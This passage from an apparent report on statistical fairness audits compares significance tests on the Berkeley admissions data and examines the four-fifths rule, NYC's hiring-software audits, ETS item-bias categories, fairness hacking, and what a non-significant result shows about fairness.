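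They also corrected for picking out the most extreme department. The department with the strongest bias against women had a p-value of 0.00069, but the chance that at least one of 85 fair departments would have a p-value that low is 0.057. The strongest bias against men remained significant after the correction, at 0.002. When they pooled five years of decisions to get more cases per department, two departments had a significant shortage of women even after correction for 94 tests. One had admitted 16 fewer women than expected (29%), and the other 40 fewer (7%). Two other departments had a significant shortage of men.

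### The six largest departments

Most people now learn about the case through a smaller table, UCBAdmissions, which comes with the statistical software R. According to R Documentation's *Student Admissions at UC Berkeley*, it covers the six largest departments and 4,526 applicants. *Roster of applicants to six major departments at UC Berkeley* notes that the table's counts do not appear in the 1975 article and that their origin is unclear.

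| Department | Men admitted | Women admitted | Men admitted, minus expected | Pearson's statistic | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 512 of 825 (62%) | 89 of 108 (82%) | −19.4 | 17.25 | 0.00003 |
| B | 353 of 560 (63%) | 17 of 25 (68%) | −1.2 | 0.25 | 0.61 |
| C | 120 of 325 (37%) | 202 of 593 (34%) | +6.0 | 0.75 | 0.39 |
| D | 138 of 417 (33%) | 131 of 375 (35%) | −3.6 | 0.30 | 0.59 |
| E | 53 of 191 (28%) | 94 of 393 (24%) | +4.9 | 1.00 | 0.32 |
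| F | 22 of 373 (6%) | 24 of 341 (7%) | −2.0 | 0.38 | 0.54 |

Overall, these departments admitted 45% of men and 30% of women. Departments A and B admitted nearly two thirds of their applicants, and 51% of the men but only 7% of the women applied to them. The next table gives the main test results. The University of Toronto's *Contingency Tables with R* contains the pooled and summed chi-squared tests, and the other results can be calculated from the same counts.

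| Test | Statistic | Degrees of freedom | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pearson's test on the pooled table | 92.2 | 1 | Under 0.001 |
| CMH | 1.52 | 1 | 0.22 |
| CMH with continuity correction | 1.43 | 1 | 0.23 |
| Summed chi-squared | 19.9 | 6 | 0.003 |
| Summed G | 21.7 | 6 | 0.001 |
| Fisher's method, two-sided | 28.1 | 12 | 0.005 |

Testing the same null hypothesis on the same 4,526 people, an auditor who used the CMH test would report that department explains the gap, while one who used any of the last three tests would report that admission depends on sex even within departments.

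The result also depends on the amount of data. The CMH test rejects the null on the full campus data but not on these six departments, because they account for only 15 of the 60 extra women.

### Directional and omnibus tests

The CMH test is directional, with power mainly against disparities that run the same way in most strata. Department A admitted 19 fewer men than expected, but C and E together admitted 11 more, which offsets over half of the shortfall. The summed tests are omnibus and have some power against departures of any pattern, so department A's chi-squared statistic of 17.2 counts in full toward the total of 19.9. Neither kind of test finds a significant disparity in the other five departments, where the CMH statistic is 0.12 (p = 0.72) and the summed chi-squared statistic is 2.7 on five degrees of freedom (p = 0.75).

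The G statistic shows how much of the dependence runs in the same direction across departments. University of Toronto's *The Berkeley Graduate Admissions Data* fits a model in which sex may affect admission, but with the same odds ratio (men's odds of admission divided by women's) in every department. The best-fitting common odds ratio leaves a G statistic of 20.2 on five degrees of freedom. Since the summed G statistic is 21.7, a common effect of sex accounts for only 1.5 of it, almost exactly the CMH statistic. The other 20.2 comes from differences in the odds ratio between departments, which add nothing to the CMH statistic.

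An omnibus test is less powerful than the CMH test when the disparity runs in the same direction in every department. Suppose every department favours men equally, by just enough to give the CMH test 80% power. In large samples, the summed chi-squared test then has about 50% power with six departments and about 15% with 85. Power falls because each extra department raises the threshold for rejection without making the disparity larger.

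Even two directional comparisons can disagree, because they can weight the departments differently. *Sex Bias in Graduate Admissions?* (Freedman, Pisani and Purves, 1998) weights each department by its total number of applicants. The average admission rate is then 39% for men and 43% for women. The unrounded gap of 4.3 points is about 2.3 standard errors from zero, so a test on it would reject at the 5% level (p ≈ 0.02). The weights implicit in the CMH test give a gap of only 1.8 points. Department A has 21% of the applicants but only 11% of the CMH weight, because so few women applied there.

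The CMH weights are efficient if the disparity is similar across departments. Freedman and colleagues' weights are suited to estimating what the admission rates would be if men and women had applied to the departments in the same proportions. An auditor can defend either choice, but only one of them leads to rejecting the null hypothesis here.

### Tests for equal odds ratios

A homogeneity test checks whether a disparity is the same in every stratum. Its null hypothesis is that all the odds ratios are equal, but not necessarily equal to one. In the Berkeley table, the odds ratios range from 0.35 in department A to 1.22 in department E. The Toronto model above provides one such test, with a G statistic of 20.2 on five degrees of freedom and a p-value of 0.001. Woolf's test, which has a p-value of 0.003, compares the logarithm of each department's odds ratio with an average of these logarithms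 that gives more weight to the more precise estimates.

The help page for R's CMH function, *Cochran-Mantel-Haenszel Chi-Squared Test for Count Data*, uses Berkeley as an example. It first reports no evidence of an association after adjusting for department, then concludes from Woolf's test that the Mantel–Haenszel test "cannot be used".

That warning is too strong for a test of conditional independence. If admission is independent of sex in every department, every odds ratio equals one, so unequal odds ratios cannot cause the CMH test to reject a true null too often. But they do reduce its power, and they make a single summary odds ratio misleading. The department-adjusted odds ratio in McGill University's *Berkeley Data* is 0.91, which suggests a slight advantage for women and describes department A badly.

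*The FREQ Procedure*, the manual for another statistical package, SAS, is more accurate. It explains that a non-significant CMH result may mean either that there is no association or that no one pattern is strong or consistent enough to dominate.

A homogeneity test also needs plenty of data. The common Breslow–Day test compares the count in each stratum with the count expected under a shared odds ratio. According to SAS, it requires a fairly large sample in every stratum, with at least 80% of the expected counts above 5, and may have little power even then. Zelen's exact test avoids the large-sample approximation by listing the possible tables, much as Fisher's exact test does, but it is still limited by the amount of data. A small audit may therefore miss both the disparity in one department and the difference between departments.

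### The same admissions with a tenth of the applicants

Dividing every count by ten keeps all the admission rates the same and divides each Pearson statistic by ten. (The counts are no longer whole numbers, but rounding them hardly changes the results.)

| Test | 4,526 applicants | About 453 applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Pearson's test on the pooled table | 92.2 (p under 0.001) | 9.2 (p = 0.002) |
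| CMH, uncorrected | 1.52 (p = 0.22) | 0.15 (p = 0.70) |
| Summed chi-squared | 19.9 (p = 0.003) | 2.0 (p = 0.92) |
| Equal odds ratios, G test | 20.2 (p = 0.001) | 2.0 (p = 0.85) |
| Department A alone | 17.2 (p under 0.001) | 1.7 (p = 0.19) |

An auditor with the smaller sample would find a significant gap overall and nothing significant within departments. They would naturally conclude that department explains the gap, even though department A still admits 82% of women and 62% of men. If they followed R's advice and tested for equal odds ratios, they would get no warning either.

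A real sample of 453 people would also vary by chance. If the rates in the full table were the true rates, the pooled test would reject in about 86% of such samples, the summed chi-squared test in about 14% and the CMH test in about 7%. For 80% power, the pooled test needs about 390 applicants and the summed test about 3,100. With a sample between those sizes, an auditor will usually detect the raw gap but has less than an 80% chance of detecting the dependence within departments. These figures may be optimistic, because the observed disparity in department A could be larger than the true disparity.

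### Matching the test to the complaint

The choice of test depends on what the auditor needs to find out.

| Question | Suitable test | Result for the six departments |
|---|---|---|
| Did men and women have the same chance of admission overall? | Pearson's test on the pooled table | Rejects, in favour of men |
| Did departments, on balance, favour one sex? | CMH | Does not reject |
| Did any department's decisions depend on sex? | Summed chi-squared | Rejects |
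| Did departments differ in how sex was related to admission? | Homogeneity test | Rejects |
| Which department's decisions depended on sex? | A test in each department, corrected for six tests | A, in favour of women |

If a woman complains that departments generally disadvantage female applicants, the relevant test is a one-sided CMH test. Its p-value is 0.89, so it doesn't support her complaint. A male applicant rejected by department A has a different complaint, which a campus-wide average can't settle. The p-value for department A is 0.0002, even after a Bonferroni correction for six tests.

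Bickel and colleagues saw that bias is hard to define for a whole campus, where strong biases in opposite directions could add up to zero. They said there were no easy answers, but offered the CMH test as a reasonable measure of net bias.

As with a single small table, the 5% level holds only if the auditor chooses the test in advance. If an auditor runs both the CMH and the summed chi-squared test on six large departments and reports unfairness when either rejects, a fair university would fail about 9% of the time. If the university can choose which result to publish, it fails only when both tests reject. A fair university would then fail about 1% of the time, but many unfair ones would also pass. Berkeley's six departments would pass, because the CMH test does not reject.

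An auditor who wants to guard against both kinds of disparity can plan to run both tests, each at the 2.5% level (a Bonferroni correction). The six departments fail by that rule because the summed test's p-value is 0.003.

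## Hiring and educational-testing rules that depend on significance

In US hiring, a gap between groups that is not statistically significant can end an inquiry into the employer. The Educational Testing Service (ETS), which runs exams such as the GRE, classifies an exam question as having negligible bias if the gap is not significant. Employers and questions with small samples therefore tend to pass under these rules, whatever the true disparity.

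### The four-fifths rule

In 1978, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) and three other US agencies adopted the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures. Under the guidelines, an employer compares each group's selection rate, the share of its applicants who are selected, with that of the group with the highest rate. According to the Code of Federal Regulations (2024), agencies generally regard a rate below four fifths of the highest as evidence of adverse impact. The employer then has to show that the selection procedure is related to the job.

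Because the four-fifths rule uses a ratio, the gap it allows in percentage points depends on how selective the employer is. An employer who hires 50% of male applicants can hire as few as 40% of female applicants, a gap of 10 points, while one who hires 5% of male applicants is allowed a gap of only 1 point. The result also depends on whether one compares pass rates or failure rates. If 96% of one group and 90% of another pass a background check, the ratio of pass rates is 0.94, which satisfies the rule, but the second group fails 2.5 times as often.

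The ratio does not account for sample size. Suppose a fair employer hires half of all applicants, and an unfair one hires 50% of men and 35% of women, a true ratio of 0.7. The table uses a normal approximation to show how often the four-fifths rule flags the fair employer and how often a significance test at the 5% level fails to flag the unfair one.

| People per group | Fair employer fails the four-fifths rule | Unfair employer's gap is not significant |
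|---|---|---|
| 20 | 46% | 84% |
| 50 | 26% | 66% |
| 100 | 11% | 42% |
| 200 | 3% | 13% |
| 500 | Under 0.1% | Under 1% |

Roth, Bobko and Switzer (2006), in *Modeling the behavior of the 4/5ths rule for determining adverse impact*, simulated two-stage hiring with majority and minority applicants drawn from identical populations. The 4/5ths rule still often indicated adverse impact.

### The exception for small numbers

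The guidelines include an exception for these false alarms. A ratio below four fifths may not count as adverse impact if the difference is based on small numbers and is not statistically significant. EEOC's *Uniform Employee Selection Guidelines*, the agencies' set of questions and answers, gives the example of an employer that hires 16 of 80 white applicants (20%) and 3 of 20 black applicants (15%). The ratio is 0.75, which fails the rule, but the p-value is about 0.61 by Pearson's test. The agencies would not assume adverse impact here without other evidence.

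The agencies consider it generally inappropriate to act on numbers this small, because a single hire decides the result. If the employer had hired one more black applicant and one fewer white applicant, the hiring rates would have been 20% for black applicants and 19% for white applicants.

A result can survive this one-person check without being statistically significant. The employer in the earlier example approved all three men and none of the three women. If one of those approvals had gone to a woman instead, the men would still lead by two to one, so the result survives the check. Yet Fisher's exact test gives a p-value of 0.10, which an employer could cite as grounds for the exception.

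The agencies' example also doesn't show that the employer treats the groups equally. Suppose the true hiring rates were 20% for white applicants and 10% for black applicants. In a round with 80 white and 20 black applicants, the gap would be significant under Pearson's test only about 14% of the time, so an employer who hires black applicants at half the white rate would usually qualify for the exception.

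When the numbers are too small to be reliable, the guidelines allow the agencies to consider the procedure's results over a longer period, or its results when other employers used it in the same way. Under the questions and answers, a lower selection rate that persists long enough to form a pattern counts as adverse impact. In the example, the auditor would need about 510 applicants in the same proportions, or roughly five such rounds, to reach 80% power.

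### When the ratio passes and the test fails

Large employers have the reverse problem. If a company hires 2,500 of 5,000 men and 2,250 of 5,000 women, the ratio is 0.9, which is above four fifths, but the gap is five standard errors. Under the guidelines, such a difference can still be adverse impact if it is significant "in both statistical and practical terms". The agencies give the example of an arrest-record check that 96% of non-Hispanic white people and 90% of Hispanic people would pass.

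In *Jones v. City of Boston* (2014), a federal appeals court considered a drug test on police officers' hair. Nearly all black and white officers passed, so the ratio of their pass rates was close to one, but black officers failed more often, and the difference was statistically significant. The court ruled that the city could not use the four-fifths rule to dismiss that difference. The city could still argue at the next stage of the case that the test was necessary for the job.

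The amount of data needed for the two standards to agree varies widely with the selection rates. If the observed rates are 50% and 40%, a ratio of exactly 0.8, the gap becomes significant with about 190 people per group. At 5% and 4%, which is the same ratio, it takes about 3,300 per group. An employer who hires a very small share of its applicants can therefore fall below four fifths for years without a significant result.

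### Which test to use in hiring

The guidelines do not specify a significance test, so employers and their opponents have to choose one. *Testing for adverse impact when sample size is small* (Collins and Morris, 2008) used simulated hiring data to compare the tests' type I error rates and power. Collins and Morris concluded that significance testing was of limited value in small samples because every test had low power.

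Collins and Morris found that, among the tests they compared, the common Z-test on the difference between two rates, which is equivalent to Pearson's chi-squared test, performed reasonably well except in extremely small samples. They advised against Fisher's exact test and the Yates correction, which rejected true null hypotheses much less often than the significance level allows and had substantially lower power. In the agencies' example, with true rates of 20% and 10%, switching from Pearson's test to Fisher's lowers the power from about 14% to about 10%.

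They also examined a test that Graham Upton proposed in 1982, which multiplies Pearson's statistic by (n − 1)/n, where n is the total number of applicants. The result equals the CMH statistic for a single stratum. Upton's test controlled false positives slightly better in some conditions, but usually led to the same decision as the Z-test. With four men and four women, for instance, four approvals against one gives a Pearson statistic of 4.8. Upton's adjustment reduces it to 4.2, still above the cut-off of 3.84, so the test's size remains 7%.

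This advice conflicts with the recommendation of Lydersen and colleagues to use only tests whose false-positive rate never exceeds the significance level. Collins and Morris were willing to accept slightly more false positives to gain power. That choice is easier to defend in an adverse-impact case than in a final verdict of discrimination, since the employer can still show that the procedure is job-related.

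### The federal rules in late 2026

The US government is withdrawing from this area of law. In December 2025, Smith (2025) wrote in *Compliance Roundup* that the EEOC was reportedly ending its investigations of disparate impact, the legal theory under which a neutral practice can be unlawful because of its effects. On June 9, 2026, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded in *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026) that the Uniform Guidelines are unconstitutional. It argued mainly that liability for unequal results alone pressures employers to make decisions by race to balance their numbers.

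On that reading, even a highly significant disparity would not be enough for liability. The plaintiff would have to prove that a specific practice caused the disparity and that an equally effective alternative would reduce it. The employer would need only a reasonable business purpose for the practice. The Office of Legal Counsel would still accept statistics as one piece of evidence of intentional discrimination. A group of former EEOC leaders called the opinion "legally flawed", according to the law firm Husch Blackwell.

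The EEOC then announced plans to rescind its interpretive guidelines. National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026) gives November 2026 as the projected date for the final rule and January 2027 as its effective date. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reported that the proposal had gone to the White House for review, but there was no report of a final rule by early December.

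Rescission would remove the EEOC's four-fifths rule but not the underlying law. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, the main federal statute on employment discrimination, has included disparate impact since Congress amended it in 1991, and private plaintiffs can still sue. The law firm Hinckley Allen points out in *DOJ and EEOC Shake Up Employment Discrimination Landscape* that the Justice Department's opinion does not bind employers. New York and New Jersey have also recently written disparate impact into state law.

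### New York City's audits of hiring software

New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began to enforce in July 2023, covers software that scores or screens candidates for jobs and promotions. An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year and the employer has published a summary of the results.

The auditor calculates an impact ratio for each sex, each racial or ethnic group, and each combination of the two, dividing the group's selection rate by the highest rate of any group, as in the four-fifths rule. If the tool produces scores, the auditor replaces the selection rate with the share of the group that scores above the median for the whole sample. The law requires no significance test or confidence interval and sets no minimum ratio, so a tool cannot fail the audit. The city's rules allow employers to use test data when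 they have too few records for a "statistically significant" audit, but do not define the term.

When an audit reports no measure of uncertainty, its smallest groups can distort the results for every group. Suppose a fair tool selects half of 500 applicants, and one group has 10 members. In 17% of audits, at least seven of those 10 will be selected by chance. That group may then have the highest selection rate, and any group with a rate of 50% will have an impact ratio of 0.71 or less.

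The rules partly address this by letting the auditor leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, provided the summary gives its size and selection rate. But the reliability of a rate depends on the number of people, not their share of the sample. In an audit of 50,000 applicants, a group of 990 falls under the 2% limit, although a comparison with everyone else could detect a disparity of under 5 points with 80% power. In an audit of 500, a group of 15 is 3% of the data and must stay in, although the minimum detectable disparity is about 30 points. (Both figures assume that the tool selects half of the other applicants.)

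Few employers seem to have published audits. For *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024), student investigators checked the websites of 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 of the notices that the law requires for candidates. The rules cover only tools that outweigh or replace human judgment, and each employer decides whether its own tool does. An outsider who finds no audit therefore cannot tell whether the employer broke the law or was not subject to it.

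Enforcement has also been weak. The New York State Comptroller reported in December 2025 that the city agency responsible for the law had reviewed 32 companies and identified one violation. The Comptroller's auditors found at least 17 possible violations among the same companies.

### Exam questions that are harder for one group

Fairness tests have been routine in educational testing for longer than in hiring, and they use far more data. A question shows differential item functioning (DIF) if people of equal ability from different groups have different chances of answering it correctly. The question is free of DIF if the answer is independent of group given ability.

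Ability is not directly observable, so testing organisations usually use the total score on the exam in its place. Each score forms a stratum, and the Mantel–Haenszel method compares the groups within strata. For a stratum of n people, let a be the number of men who answer correctly and b the number who don't, and let c and d be the same numbers for women. The combined odds ratio is

α = Σ(ad/n) / Σ(bc/n).

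If α is 1, men and women with the same score have on average the same odds of success. ETS converts α to a scale called MH D-DIF, equal to −2.35 ln α. One unit on this scale corresponds to a gap of about 10 percentage points on a question that half of people answer correctly. ETS then assigns the question to one of three categories.

| Category | Condition, ignoring the sign | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
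| A | Below 1, or not significantly different from 0 | Negligible DIF |
| B | Neither A nor C | Moderate DIF |
| C | At least 1.5, and significantly greater than 1 | Large DIF |

When assembling an exam, ETS prefers questions from category A and uses those from category C only if it needs them to cover the required content.

Because of the word "or" in the first row, a non-significant result counts as a finding of negligible bias. A question with an estimated DIF of 1.6 and a standard error of 0.9 belongs in category A, because the estimate is only 1.8 standard errors from zero. A question with an estimate of 0.1 and a standard error of 0.1 gets the same label, although there is far stronger evidence that its DIF is small.

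ETS limits this problem by requiring a minimum sample. Analyses during test assembly need at least 200 people in the smaller group and 500 in total. For analyses after an exam but before ETS reports the scores, the minimums are 300 and 700. The next table shows what happens to a question with a true DIF of 2, a disparity of about 21 points. The figures are approximate and don't account for the cases lost to stratification.

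| Smaller group | Total | Labelled A | Labelled B | Labelled C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 125 | 37% | 32% | 31% |
| 200 | 500 | 1% | 25% | 74% |
| 300 | 700 | Under 1% | 14% | 86% |
| 2,000 | 5,000 | Under 1% | Under 1% | Over 99% |

With 125 people, seriously biased questions are more likely to be labeled as having negligible bias than large bias (category C). At ETS's minimum of 500 people, they are hardly ever labeled negligible, though a quarter are still not placed in category C.

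Zwick (2012), in *A Review of ETS Differential Item Functioning Assessment Procedures*, found that the C rule often has low detection rates even in large samples, partly because a question must meet two conditions. One is that its estimated DIF must be at least 1.5. If the true DIF is exactly 1.5, the estimate falls below 1.5 about half the time, however many people take the exam.

Zwick suggested that ETS could probably relax its minimum sample sizes if it improved the flagging rules. She also suggested that better rules for combining data from several administrations would let it test more questions. The review also covers empirical Bayes methods, which use the results for other questions to make an imprecise estimate more stable. These methods can give the probability that a question belongs in each category, so a question with a small sample gets an uncertain classification instead of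 being automatically placed in category A.

The total score is an imperfect measure of ability because it may include biased questions. A common remedy, called refinement, is to remove the flagged questions from the score and repeat the analysis. Zwick found that this improves detection when most of the bias favors one group, but can reduce detection when biases for and against a group balance out. Zwick recommends refinement when the likely pattern of bias is unknown.

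False positives are the other difficulty, because an exam may have dozens of questions. *Investigating Assessment Conditions Potentially Associated with Differential Item Functioning*, a study from the testing organisation ACT, simulated exams of different lengths, difficulties and sample sizes. None of these factors raised the Mantel–Haenszel test's false positive rate unexpectedly. But when a test at the 5% level flags only about 5% of questions, many of the flags could be false. Stricter thresholds would remove some false flags but miss more biased questions, so the study supports having people review even slightly suspicious questions.

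### Choosing a favourable test

An employer who benefits from a non-significant result has a reason to look for one. Suppose it hires 30 of 60 men and 19 of 60 women, so that the women's hiring rate is 0.63 times the men's. Pearson's test gives a p-value of 0.041, but the Yates correction raises it to 0.063. The employer could also report its hiring in three rounds of 20 men and 20 women. With 10 men hired in each round and six, six and seven women, the smallest Pearson p-value would be 0.20. Either choice makes the result non-significant, and both sound technical and cautious.

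*Fairness Hacking* (Meding and Hagendorff, 2024) describes two forms of this practice and compares them with p-hacking, the search for a significant result by trying many analyses. In the first, the developer keeps one fairness metric but adds or removes protected attributes until the system looks fair. In the second, the developer keeps the attributes and searches for a metric that the system satisfies. The college algorithm described earlier satisfies equalized odds but violates demographic parity, so its developer could truthfully report the equalized odds result and omit the other.

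A company that wants to pass an audit needs a non-significant result, so it benefits from small samples, weak tests and many strata. This is the opposite of ordinary p-hacking, since a scientist usually wants a small p-value and benefits from larger samples. Rules against p-hacking that only limit false positives, such as a correction for multiple tests, therefore make it easier for the company to pass.

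Black, Gillis and Hall (2024), in *D-hacking*, describe a related problem: a developer may train many models and keep the one with the smallest disparity in a particular sample, but that result may not hold for new people. Developers can do this without intending to deceive anyone. Suppose 20 models all have a true disparity of 10 points, with selection rates around 50%, and the developer tests each on a separate sample of 100 men and 100 women. The chance that at least one model will show a disparity of 2 points or less is 83%, but using that model will still produce a disparity of 10 points among future applicants. Black and colleagues argue that regulators should require developers to measure bias and should also specify how to check that a reduction in bias is robust.

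### Fixed rules and their limits

Fixed rules take away many of these choices. ETS applies the same test and thresholds to every question, so the writer of a doubtful question cannot ask for a more lenient method. Local Law 144 prescribes the metric and the groups, but employers keep some control over the data and over whether to treat their software as covered. Meding and Hagendorff think that existing remedies for p-hacking, such as registering the analysis before seeing the data, can also limit the first form of fairness hacking. They consider the remedies for metric-shopping much less developed.

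A fixed rule also gives an outside auditor something definite to check. Pymetrics, which screened job applicants with computer games, promised that its models would satisfy the four-fifths rule before any employer used them. *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms* (Wilson and colleagues, 2021) describes how researchers from Northeastern University examined the source code and data to see whether the company kept this promise. They found that it did, and also looked for ways staff could bypass the check by accident or on purpose.

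Critics objected that the company had paid for the audit and that its employees were among the paper's co-authors. The audit's narrow scope is a more lasting limitation, because the auditors checked the company's own standard and did not assess whether the games predicted performance at work. A model can also meet a fixed threshold with no margin. If its true impact ratio is exactly 0.8, about half of later hiring rounds will fall below 0.8.

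Fixing the test also doesn't make it more powerful. A rule that treats a non-significant result as a pass therefore needs to require a minimum amount of data, as ETS does for its questions.

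## What a non-rejection tells an auditor

A passed test is evidence of fairness only to the extent that an unfair system would probably have failed it. Bayes' rule gives how much a pass should change the probability that the system is fair.

### From a pass to a probability

Suppose an auditor believes that an employer is either fair or biased by a stated amount. The odds of fairness are the probability that the employer is fair divided by the probability that it is biased. If the test does not reject, the auditor multiplies these odds by

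(1 − type I error rate) / (1 − power).

If the test does not reject, the auditor multiplies the odds that the employer is fair by the chance that a fair employer passes, divided by the chance that the biased one does. If the test rejects, the auditor multiplies the odds of bias by the power divided by the type I error rate. Bayarri, Benjamin and colleagues (2015) recommend in *Rejection Odds and Rejection Ratios* that researchers report this second ratio whenever they plan an experiment.

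With four men and four women, Fisher's exact test has a type I error rate of 0.8% for a fair employer who approves half of all applicants, and 17% power against a biased one who approves 80% of men and 20% of women. A non-rejection therefore multiplies the odds of fairness by 0.992/0.832, or 1.19, so an auditor who began with a 50% probability of fairness should move to 54%. The table repeats the calculation for other tests with the same two employers. The last row is for any test with the conventional error rates.

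| Test | Type I error rate | Power | Probability of fairness after a pass | Probability of bias after a rejection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fisher, 3 per group | 0% | 0% | 50% | Never rejects |
| Fisher, 4 per group | 0.8% | 17% | 54% | 96% |
| Pearson, 4 per group | 7.0% | 50% | 65% | 88% |
| Fisher, 10 per group | 1.3% | 64% | 73% | 98% |
| Barnard, 10 per group | 4.2% | 81% | 83% | 95% |
| Conventional error rates | 5% | 80% | 83% | 94% |

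When Fisher's test is run on eight people, a rejection is convincing, but a pass is nearly worthless as evidence of fairness. An employer would have to pass 17 such audits in a row, each on new decisions, to raise the probability of fairness from 50% to 95%. If the test had the conventional error rates, two passes would be enough.

The effect of a pass also depends on the auditor's initial probability of fairness and the size of the suspected bias. An initial probability of 20% rises to 23% after a pass on Fisher's test with eight people, and to 54% after a pass on a test with the conventional error rates. In Wang's example, where the system selected 12 of 40 people in one group and 80 of 200 in the other, the test had about 24% power to detect a 10-point disparity, so a pass raises an initial probability of 50% to only 56%.

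All these figures use only whether the test rejected, and the underlying counts can favor the opposite conclusion. Greenland (2012), in *Nonsignificance Plus High Power Does Not Imply Support for the Null*, invents a drug trial with 48 adverse events among 1,000 treated patients and 32 among 1,000 on a placebo. An auditor might see the same counts for wrongful refusals of women and men. The p-value is 0.07, and the test had about 87% power to detect a doubling of the rate. The non-rejection alone raises the odds of equal rates over a doubled rate about sevenfold. But the counts are 2.3 times as probable if the rate is doubled as if the rates are equal, because the observed ratio of 1.5 is proportionally closer to 2 than to 1.

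Error Statistics' *Nonsignificance Plus High Power Does Not Imply Support for the Null* (2016) accepts Greenland's point but argues that the fault lies with people who misread power analysis, not with the method. Either way, an auditor who has the counts should use them.

### Is anything exactly fair?

The calculation gives some probability to a disparity of exactly zero. Critics of hypotheses like this object that two groups' true rates are hardly ever exactly equal. If exact fairness has a prior probability of zero, no number of passed tests can raise that probability.

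The strength of this objection depends on the process. Bayarri and colleagues contrast two cancer trials. In one, adding steroids to chemotherapy might do essentially nothing, so a hypothesis of zero effect is plausible. The other compares radiation with chemotherapy, and there is no reason to expect such different treatments to work equally well. Similarly, a lender's program that approves people by credit score alone exactly satisfies independence given the score, while a committee of human interviewers almost certainly doesn't.

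In a small sample, an auditor can also use exact fairness as an approximation for near fairness. With Wang's group sizes, the test rejects about 5.2% of the time when the true disparity is 1 percentage point and 5% of the time when there is none, so a pass is almost equally strong evidence for either over a 10-point disparity. With 10,000 people per group and rates around 40%, the test rejects a 1-point disparity about 30% of the time, and the difference between exact and near fairness starts to matter.

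The same problem arises in the simulated cities described earlier, even when the null hypothesis closely approximates the legitimate differences between places. With such a null, the test in *A fairness threshold is not a portable standard* flagged 5.0% of fair cities at 400 observations and 10.2% at 1,600. The paper recommends also reporting the verdict under neighbouring versions of the null.

The more useful reply to the critics is to stop asking whether the disparity is zero and ask how large it is.

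### What an interval adds

A 95% confidence interval contains the disparities that a test at the 5% level would not reject. If auditors repeated the sampling many times and recalculated the interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true disparity.

In Wang's example, the gap is −10 points with a standard error of 8 points. The 95% interval is −10 ± 1.96 × 8, or about −26 to +6 points. It contains zero, so the system passes, but it also contains a 25-point disadvantage for the smaller group. Wang advises the auditor to collect more evidence, avoid confident claims in either direction, and consider whether the possible harm justifies precautions in the meantime.

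If an auditor assumes beforehand that every size of gap is equally likely, the same figures give a 24% chance that the true gap is within 5 points of zero and an 11% chance that the smaller group's disadvantage exceeds 20 points.

The p-value alone does not show this uncertainty. Suppose a much larger audit finds that a system selects 39% of 4,000 people in one group and 40% of 20,000 in another. The p-value is 0.24, close to the 0.21 in Wang's example, but the confidence interval for the difference runs from −2.7 to +0.7 percentage points. Both systems pass, but only the larger audit rules out a serious disparity.

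Even identical approval rates are weak evidence of fairness in a tiny sample. If an employer approves two of four men and two of four women, the observed gap is zero and every test in this report gives a large p-value. Yet Robert Newcombe's method, which remains usable in small samples, gives an interval for the true gap of −49 to +49 percentage points.

The interval has to be for the gap itself, because the two groups' separate intervals can overlap even when the gap is significant. People often take such an overlap to mean that the groups do not differ. If an employer approves 50 of 100 men and 36 of 100 women, the intervals for the two rates (40% to 60% and 27% to 45%) overlap, but the 14-point gap is significant (p = 0.04).

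Intervals also help to identify fragile verdicts. *Same Model, Different People* (2026) examined whether fairness verdicts changed when the same models ran under different numerical settings. Six of the 17 pass-or-fail verdicts whose interval contained the 5-point criterion changed, compared with none of the 43 whose interval excluded it. The paper reports no significance test for this comparison because the verdicts share records and the comparison was not planned in advance.

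An interval accounts only for sampling error. It does not correct for a biased or filtered set of records, and it is too narrow if the cases are not independent. Wang gives the example of a language-model audit that repeats each of 10 prompt templates 100 times with different names. This provides much less information than 1,000 separate prompts would.

Some developers now account for sampling uncertainty during training. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* describes a method called SAFER, which mainly penalises a model for disparities that stand out from sampling noise. This keeps training from reducing accuracy to remove gaps that may be due to chance. But a real disparity in a very small subgroup may also get little correction, so the absence of a penalty does not show that the model is fair.

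### Power calculated after the result

After a non-significant result, some analysts calculate "observed power", the power the test would have if the true disparity equalled the observed one. If observed power is high, they take the result as good evidence of fairness. Hoenig and Heisey (2001), in *The Abuse of Power*, found articles in 19 applied journals that advocated calculating power after the experiment.

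Observed power adds no information beyond the p-value, because the p-value determines it. For a two-sided test at the 5% level with a normal approximation, the two correspond as follows:

| p-value | Observed power |
|---|---|
| 0.05 | 50% |
| 0.10 | 38% |
| 0.21 | 24% |
| 0.50 | 10% |
| 1 | 5% |

In this kind of test, a non-significant result therefore never has high observed power. An employer with a p-value of 0.06 also has higher observed power than one with a p-value of 0.60, so the analyst would have to say that the first employer's pass is better evidence of fairness, even though its data fit fairness worse. Hoenig and Heisey call this the power approach paradox.

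The 24% power in Wang's example is observed power, because it assumes true rates of 30% and 40%, the same as in the sample. If those are the true rates, about 24% of similar audits would reject, but this figure adds no information about the audit already done.

Hoenig and Heisey extend the criticism to the minimum detectable disparity, which some analysts treat as an upper limit on the true disparity after a test fails to reject. In one of their examples, expressed in percentage points, the observed gap is 20 points and the interval runs from −0.1 to 40.1. The interval includes 40, so the data don't rule out a gap that large, even though the test had 97% power to detect it. The minimum detectable disparity is useful for deciding whether an audit is worth running, but once the results are in, the interval shows which disparities remain plausible.

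It also doesn't help to declare a system fair whenever the test had at least 80% power to detect, say, a 5-point disparity and did not reject, because this rule gets stricter as the sample grows. With error rates of about 10% to 15%, an observed gap of up to 3.5 points would pass with 680 people per group, but only a gap below 0.35 points would pass with 68,000. A system with an observed gap of 1 point would fail in the larger sample, although the data would show that the true gap is far below 5 points. An equivalence test, which the next section explains, avoids this problem.

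Power is also easy to manipulate. Greenland was an expert witness in a lawsuit over whether the drug gabapentin raises the risk of suicidal behaviour. The other side's expert reported 80% power to detect a risk 3.18 times as high, assuming a baseline rate from trials of many other drugs. The power to detect a doubled risk was under 25% with that baseline, and under 10% with the rate in the gabapentin trials. Those trials had three cases in total, and the interval for the odds ratio ran from 0.11 to 41. An employer defending its hiring could report high power by making similar assumptions.

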